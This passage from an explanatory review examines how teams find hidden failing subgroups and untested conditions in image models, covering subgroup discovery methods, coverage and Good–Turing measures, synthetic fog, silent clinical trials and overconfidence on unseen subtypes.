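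| Source of the group | Guesses that held up |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the guesses based on its groups were wrong.

Guesses were no more likely to be right when they fitted most of the images. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the participant's description, 60% of the guesses were right, compared with 61% of all guesses based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. A method might return 20 photographs of trains in snow that the network missed and leave out the many that the network recognized. Participants also often disagreed with each other, and all three people who looked at a group gave the same description for only a quarter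 of the groups from the two methods.

A team therefore has to treat a discovered group as a suggestion, then collect all the matching images, including those the model got right, and measure accuracy on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for the collection step that takes a description and looks for every example that fits it.

The study was small, and its network missed between 17% and 42% of the objects in the five categories. A model with 99% accuracy gives researchers far fewer errors to examine. On a test of 10,000 images, it makes only 100 errors, so a subgroup with 79% accuracy, 20 points below the model's average, can contain at most 476 images.

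### Newer discovery methods

Discovery methods have improved since then. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for a group of images that is both badly classified and compact, meaning that its members are close neighbours in the embedding. Their method gives each of the n images a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, with Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

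lᵢ is the model's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards errors, the second rewards similarity, and λ sets the balance between them. α limits the group to a chosen share of the data.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with Domino on 886 of the cases that Domino's developers made public. The table shows the average number of images from the known failing subgroup among each method's ten highest-ranked images.

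| Why the subgroup failed | Domino | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Few training examples | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Their most relevant result for very accurate models comes from a hair-colour classifier on CelebA. It was right on 98.2% of people without blond hair, but the method found a group on which it was right only 75.7% of the time. The researchers describe the images in this group as women in the styles of the last century, a property that few people would have thought to label.

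They also ran the method on BDD100k, the driving collection. Average precision for pedestrians was 71.4% overall and 53.8% in the group that the method picked out, and the sample images from that group were all taken at night. Li and colleagues had already audited the same collection using its day and night labels and found that detectors missed more pedestrians at night, so the method pointed to a real weakness without using those labels. Without that audit, blaming night conditions based on the sample images would have been the kind of guess that often failed in the user study.

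*GH-ESD* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, starts from the descriptions instead. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model rates how well each object fits them. The program keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. On a benchmark of failures experts had defined by hand, 73% of the ten top-ranked examples were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. However, the program looks for the steepest rise across many small windows of data, some with as few as five objects, so the rise it finds may be due to chance. The researchers also offer a stricter version based on rank correlation.

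### Monitoring medical models

Hospitals might use subgroup discovery to monitor a model already in use. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues simplified Domino so that it can group images without the right answers, though measuring accuracy in each group still requires them. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so that a model would learn them as shortcuts. An audit based only on the lines missed the largest gaps in accuracy. The discovery method was given no information about either mark, yet it found groups whose accuracies matched the true ones.

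Results on unaltered images are harder to interpret. On skin lesions, the method found a group of 738 images on which the model was 5% accurate. In 721 of these images the lesion was harmless, so the model must have called nearly all of those lesions cancerous. The method uses the model's predictions to form groups, so it may mostly have grouped false alarms together.

The same question arises in the 2026 study of enlarged hearts, where the method sorted the X-rays into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, a wider range than in the audit by label. The table shows four of these groups. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model found, and specificity is the share of other X-rays that it correctly identified as not showing one.

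| Group | What the images have in common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | The model predicted an enlarged heart | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| A9 | Women, support devices, positive predictions | 77% | 59% | 83% |
| A4 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 89% | 39% | 96% |
| A14 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 91% | 15% | 98% |

A5 is the worst group, but it doesn't help much in identifying which patients are at risk. The model gave almost everyone in it a positive result, so its 61% accuracy is roughly the share of those positive results that were right. Comparing A4 with A14 is more useful. Both contain patients with tubes or other devices, and their accuracies are similar, but the model found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. None of the dataset's labels explains the difference, so a radiologist would have to look through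 the images, as one did with the collapsed lungs.

### Whether an average represents its parts

A reader who sees only a benchmark score can't run any of these searches. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose that developers publish a second number, HARMONY, to show whether the average is a fair summary of the benchmark's subdomains. To find the subdomains, they group questions to which a language model responds with similar probabilities. If subdomain i makes up a share wᵢ of the benchmark, the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ and its overall accuracy is μ, then

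Kᵢ = exp( −((aᵢ − μ)/b)² )

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −( Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ) / log k

where k is the number of subdomains and b depends on how widely their accuracies are spread. Kᵢ is close to 1 if accuracy on the subdomain is close to the average and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. HARMONY ranges from 0 to 1. It is high when many subdomains of similar size have accuracies near the average.

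The researchers computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed questions that were too similar to others and scored the models again. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, which had high HARMONY, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with low HARMONY. Part of this difference may be because they removed a larger share of the questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY.

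The number this formula gives can be hard to interpret, as it is for the invented pedestrian detector when day and night are the two subdomains.

| Share of night images | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.8% | 60% | 0.03 |
| 2% | 99% | 99% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 60% | 1 |

The second detector has no weakness at night, but its HARMONY is low because the test has so few night images. The last detector has a serious weakness but a perfect HARMONY score, because two subdomains of equal size are always equally far from their average. Benchmarks with more subdomains are less prone to this, but the accuracy on each subdomain is still more informative than HARMONY. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY alongside subdomain accuracies, not in place of them.

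### Conditions with no examples

They also warn that a high score doesn't rule out narrow coverage. If the pedestrian test had only its 9,800 day images, HARMONY would compare one kind of day scene with another and could still give a high score. Domino could sort the 20 remaining errors into groups, perhaps finding that several involved people in shadow, but it could not return a group of night images, because every group a discovery method finds is a subset of the images it receives. Even the guesses in the user study were checked only against other photographs in the same collection.

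Methods that begin with a written description can also reveal that a condition is missing from the data, as when a language model proposes "bicycle at night" and no image fits. A team could learn the same thing by working through a safety engineer's list. It would still have no examples on which to measure accuracy in that condition, so it would have to obtain some or estimate the accuracy in another way.

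## How to measure and test conditions the data lack

Before a team photographs the conditions its data lack, it needs to know what those conditions are and how often they are likely to occur when the model is in use. Software testers have a method for finding missing conditions, and statisticians have one for estimating how often unseen cases will occur.

### Counting pairs of conditions

Suppose a team describes its street images by four factors: five levels of light, four kinds of weather, three cameras and four road surfaces. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. Under the zero-failure rule, showing 99% accuracy on each combination would take 299 test images with no model errors, or 71,760 images in total.

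Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from the American standards institute NIST, cites studies which found that one or two settings cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Testers therefore often try to include every pair of values instead of every full combination. The street images have 95 possible pairs, such as night with rain or rain with gravel. Pair coverage is the share of these pairs that appears in at least one test image, so a test set containing 76 of them has 80% pair coverage.

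Each image contains six pairs of conditions, so twenty well-chosen combinations can cover all 95 pairs. Testing 299 images of each combination would take 5,980 images. But those twenty combinations contain at most 80 of the 248 possible triples, so the test could easily miss a failure that occurs only at night, in rain and with one particular camera.

A coverage figure can also hide a missing condition, much as an average accuracy can hide a failing subgroup. If the team has no images of unlit streets at night, one of its five light levels, then 11 of the 95 pairs are missing and coverage is 88%. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage because it shows that all 11 involve unlit streets.

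One image per pair is also too few for a learned model. Many software faults appear every time a program gets the wrong combination of inputs, so a single test can expose them. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repeated examples, so one occurrence of a combination may not influence it. In their pilot study, uneven numbers of examples sometimes improved and sometimes worsened performance, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect.

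The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to show that their data are both complete, which includes pair coverage, and representative, meaning that conditions appear about as often as in use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that the guidance doesn't specify how to quantify either property. For representativeness, they propose the Kullback–Leibler divergence

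D = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P(x) is the share of condition x expected in use and Q(x) is its share of the data. D is zero when the shares match. If 30% of driving will be at night but only 2% of the test images are night images, as with the invented pedestrian detector, D is about 0.58. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating 0.5 or more as a failure, though this is a rule of thumb and not a regulatory limit. They apply the measure to one factor at a time, so it wouldn't reveal that a dataset with plenty of night and plenty of rain has no rainy nights. Pair coverage would.

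All these figures depend on where someone draws the line between, say, dusk and night. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 leave such boundaries to each field's own standards or to expert judgement.

### Whether coverage predicts errors

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits, where it scored 99%, and then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it used, and its region on a map where a second network had placed similar-looking images close together. They then separated the rotated images into those whose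 pairs of factor values had all appeared in training and those with at least one new pair.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of pairs that were new | Accuracy, familiar pairs only | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Coverage can help pick difficult test cases, since images with a new pair were much harder. But it is a poor way to judge whether the remaining images are safe, because at 90° the network got 79% of the images with only familiar pairs wrong. The share of new pairs also stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues also report the share of training pairs that the rotated images lack, which rises steadily as accuracy falls, but a team worried about new conditions needs to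 know the share of pairs in the new images that the training data lack.

The map region was the only factor that changed much with rotation. When the researchers left it out, they found no correlation between coverage and errors.

Other researchers have measured coverage inside the network using neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. The measure is modeled on the share of a program's lines that a test runs. A 2019 critique, *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading*, objected that most possible patterns of activity belong to adversarial inputs rather than natural ones. In its first experiments, the coverage of natural images was unrelated to how many of them the network got wrong.

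Cody and colleagues present their digit results as a rebuttal. However, they measured properties of the images, not the neurons, and they concede that the criticism may be right about two of the best-known neuron-based methods. A team also can't tell from neuron coverage what to photograph next, because an inactive neuron doesn't obviously correspond to anything on the road.

### Estimating how often unseen combinations will appear

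Some missing combinations are common in use and others almost never occur. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind not seen so far:

share of unseen kinds ≈ f₁ / n

About f₁/n of future cases will be of a kind not yet seen, where n is the number of cases sampled in deployment and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them. For example, if 60 of 1,000 images each show a combination of conditions that no other image shows, about 6% of future images will show new combinations. This is because 6% of the sampled images show a combination missing from the other 999, and the next image should be new about as often. If the model is 99% accurate on combinations already seen, its overall accuracy will be between 93.1% and 99.1%, depending on how many of the new ones it gets right.

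The cases must be independent and come from the place where the model will be used. A thousand daytime images can help estimate only how many daytime combinations are missing. If the sample consists of ten frames from each of 100 drives, an unusual combination will probably appear ten times, so f₁ will be close to zero no matter how many combinations are missing.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from kinds with no examples to kinds with too few. Their blind-spot mass is

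B(k) = Σ P(x), over every kind x with fewer than k examples

where P(x) is how often kind x occurs in use. They report that with k set at five, 95% of cases are in the blind spot, both in hospital records and in data from motion sensors worn on the wrist. They conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use.

The 95% comes mostly from the counting method. The hospital data consist of 275 admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. About 261 shared their code with at most three others. A sample that small would produce a large blind spot in almost any hospital. Even with only 100 equally common diagnoses, about 86% of cases would be in the blind spot after 275 admissions, but almost none would be after 2,750.

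The researchers divided the 1,674 short recordings in the sensor data finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. On a second sensor dataset, splitting 14 activities into 78 kinds increased the measured blind spot although the data stayed the same. Anyone can raise the figure this way, so the agreement between the two datasets' results means little. A model may also do perfectly well on a kind with four examples if it has hundreds from neighbouring kinds that look nearly identical.

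Pal and colleagues calculated the figure by treating each kind's share of the sample as its true frequency, although the abstract describes it as a Good–Turing estimate. With k set at one, their method always gives zero, because unseen kinds make up 0% of the sample. With k at five, the choice of method matters less, because a Good–Turing estimate would also count kinds with exactly five examples and so be the same or slightly higher.

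### When nobody lists light

Pair coverage and the Good–Turing estimate both look better if the team forgets a factor. Suppose it leaves out light. The model will still be used on unlit streets and make the same mistakes there, but the 240 combinations become 48, and the 95 pairs become 40. The test set without unlit streets, which had 88% pair coverage, now has 100%. If 45 of the 60 combinations seen only once differ from others in the test set only in light, they now count as repeats, and the Good–Turing estimate falls from 6% to 1.5%.

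Pal and colleagues acknowledge that merging kinds can only shrink the blind spot, so they treat a figure based on coarse categories as a lower limit. A team can likewise report that at least 6% of cases will be new in terms of the four factors it listed, but it can't calculate the effect of a factor it hasn't thought of. To measure that effect, it needs cases in which unlisted factors also vary, and the ways of obtaining missing cases differ widely in how much they vary those factors.

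### Altered and rendered images

The easiest way to test a missing condition is to alter images the team already has. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The altered images keep their original labels, so a team can test 75 new conditions without labelling anything. But they also show the same objects, so these tests can't show how a model handles an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. A simulated condition may also differ from the real one. For example, simulated stains differed from the real changes between blood-cell scanners.

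Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added weather to street photographs more realistically by first estimating how far away each part of the scene was. Their fog lets through a share e^(−0.06sd) of the light from an object d metres away, where s is the fog's intensity from 0 to 1. In the thickest fog, about 30% of the light from a car 20 metres away reaches the camera, and 5% from a car at 50 metres. They tested three vehicle detectors in 4,201 settings that mixed fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, and required an F1 score of at least 0.65 for finding vehicles.

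| Detector | F1, clear images | F1, medium fog and lowest light | Settings that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s did best on clear images but was the only detector to miss the requirement in this mix of fog and darkness. Such reversals were rare. Faster R-CNN met the requirement when YOLO11s didn't in 28 settings, while YOLO11s met it when Faster R-CNN didn't in 769. The clear-weather score was a good guide to which detector to choose, but it couldn't show where that detector would fail.

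The study also describes a way to avoid testing every combination. Three weather factors at nine levels each make 729 settings. After each test, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar scores, estimates the probability p that each untested setting meets the requirement. The program measures the remaining uncertainty by adding up p(1 − p) over these settings, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. It next tests the setting with the largest expected reduction in that sum. It stopped after 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it had by then wrongly passed no more than 5% of the settings that failed the requirement and wrongly failed no more than 5% of those that met it. In the other two runs, only six and thirteen settings failed, so missing one was enough to exceed the 5% limit.

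This works for conditions that change gradually, such as fog. It would help less with a change of camera model, because there is nothing halfway between two models. The edited images also keep the same traffic in every version, whereas real snow changes how people drive, walk and dress. The researchers leave open whether their results hold in natural weather on new roads.

### Going out to collect cases

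Photographs taken in real fog and darkness avoid relying on imitations of those conditions. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes how to plan such a collection for driving. The team decides which situations the car must handle, describes existing datasets in the same terms, and plans new drives to fill the gaps. Where a dataset has no weather labels, the team can look up the time and place in a weather archive, though the archive's estimate may not match the weather the car drove through.

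A plan like this covers only the conditions on its list, and it can cover those badly. If a team takes all its night images from one car on one dry evening, it can tick off "night" and still know very little about driving at night.

Teams can also pay people to find errors, with a larger reward when the model was confident or the mistake is of a new kind. The main advantage is that people will try things nobody has listed. But the errors they find aren't a random sample. Twenty errors in a week could come from a model that fails once in a hundred cases or once in a million, so the team still has to collect ordinary cases of the same kind to measure the failure rate. People also tend to repeat whatever earns the reward most easily, and someone working at a desk can't test the model on a foggy mountain road.

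### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on real cases as they arrive, but the staff treating the patients don't see its answers. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls this stage critical because it includes the real mix of patients, equipment and working habits, which older data may not capture.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classified every kidney as blocked.

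The researchers first suspected that differences in the patients had lowered the AUC. Those in the trial were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. But adjusting the model for age and side, or removing the influence of either, raised the AUC to 0.57 at most. Then they noticed that the original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After they retrained the model on both sets of images, its AUC reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

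Few people would think to list file format as an operating condition for a kidney scan. The trial exposed the problem because the images came through the hospital's real system, including the factors no one had listed.

A silent trial can still miss conditions that don't occur while it runs. The second trial included only 28 patients with a blockage, so even if the model had found every one, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%. The team also has to wait to learn which infants need surgery. Since nobody acts on the model's answers, the trial can't show whether doctors would misunderstand them or trust them too much.

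*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that silent trials have received less attention than model development or formal clinical trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidelines for silent trials, would like them to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

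### Which subgroups to collect more of

A team that finds it has few night images might keep collecting until every subgroup is the same size. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, show that equal sizes aren't always necessary. In their mathematical model, a classifier can use a reliable feature and a possible shortcut. When both answers are equally common and the classifier favours neither, its accuracy on a subgroup is

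Φ( (m₁ + r a m₂) / √(m₁ + r² m₂) )

where m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the reliable feature and the shortcut show up in the data, r is how much the classifier relies on the shortcut, and a is 1 if the shortcut points to the right answer and −1 if it points to the wrong one. With m₁ and m₂ both at 2, a classifier that ignores the shortcut is 92.1% accurate on every subgroup. If r is 0.5, accuracy is 97.1% where the shortcut helps and 73.6% where it misleads.

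Training on equal subgroups brings r to zero, but so does any mix in which the shortcut carries no information about the answer. In this model, a dataset with 90% day and 10% night images is as good as a balanced one if half the images in each group contain a pedestrian. Pan and colleagues calculated the average subgroup accuracy for a wide range of mixes, and the best tenth all reached at least 91.8%.

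They use the slope of this average to decide which subgroups to add data to. They tested the method on image and text datasets, starting from three mixes where the theory predicted it would beat balancing, and it improved accuracy fastest. In one test on bird photographs, duplicating images until the subgroups were equal in size gave 36.6% accuracy on the worst subgroup, while duplicating them to reach the calculated mix gave 54.1%. A similar comparison, in which they removed images instead, is unreliable because the worst-subgroup accuracy they report for the balanced version (83.7%) is higher than the average over subgroups (77.7%), which is impossible.

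A more serious limit for a team worried about darkness is that the theory assumes the reliable feature is equally clear in every subgroup. It therefore covers a model that uses darkness as a shortcut, but not one that can't detect people in the dark. The team must also know its subgroups already, and most of the experiments involved only two yes-or-no properties.

### Warnings at run time

Even with carefully collected data, a model will encounter something new, and ideally it would then become less confident. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested whether this happens. They trained networks to sort images into broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, using only some of the subtypes in each, then tested the networks on the subtypes left out. Every test image still had a right answer among the categories the network had learned, because a dog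 of an unfamiliar breed is still a dog. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Images | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Living things, 17 categories | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Man-made objects, 26 categories | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| Plants and animals, 25 orders | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

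Across all the networks and datasets, accuracy on unseen subtypes fell by 7 to 40 percentage points, but average confidence fell by only 2 to 16. When the researchers applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, confidence fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes. A team that tested its warnings only on corrupted images would therefore overestimate how clearly low confidence reveals a drop in accuracy on unseen subtypes.

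Recalibrating the networks on familiar subtypes reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also did poorly. When Su and colleagues set a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images from seen subtypes, it caught only 12% to 16% of those from unseen subtypes on the first three datasets, and 6% on the fourth. If 6% of cases in use were of unseen subtypes, and the threshold caught 14% of them while still flagging 5% of the rest, it would give 554 warnings in 10,000 cases. Only 84 of those would be for unseen subtypes, and the other 516 unseen cases would be missed. Tesla's warnings came too late even in glare and fog, which visibly degrade the image, and an unseen subtype can appear in a clear one.

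The networks in these tests were trained from scratch, and none was close to 99% accurate even on familiar subtypes. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the rise in calibration error from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Su and colleagues didn't test large vision-language models, which might do better.

Variety in the training data also helped. Categories with many subtypes in training, such as dogs with 117, stayed much better calibrated on new subtypes. In a separate experiment, the researchers increased the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of images fixed, which cut the rise in calibration error from 31 to 23 points. A team can use subtype counts to decide where to trust a model. When the researchers kept only the half of the categories with the most subtypes, average overconfidence on unseen subtypes fell from 21.6 to 10.2 points, although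 they couldn't use the counts to predict which individual categories would fail.
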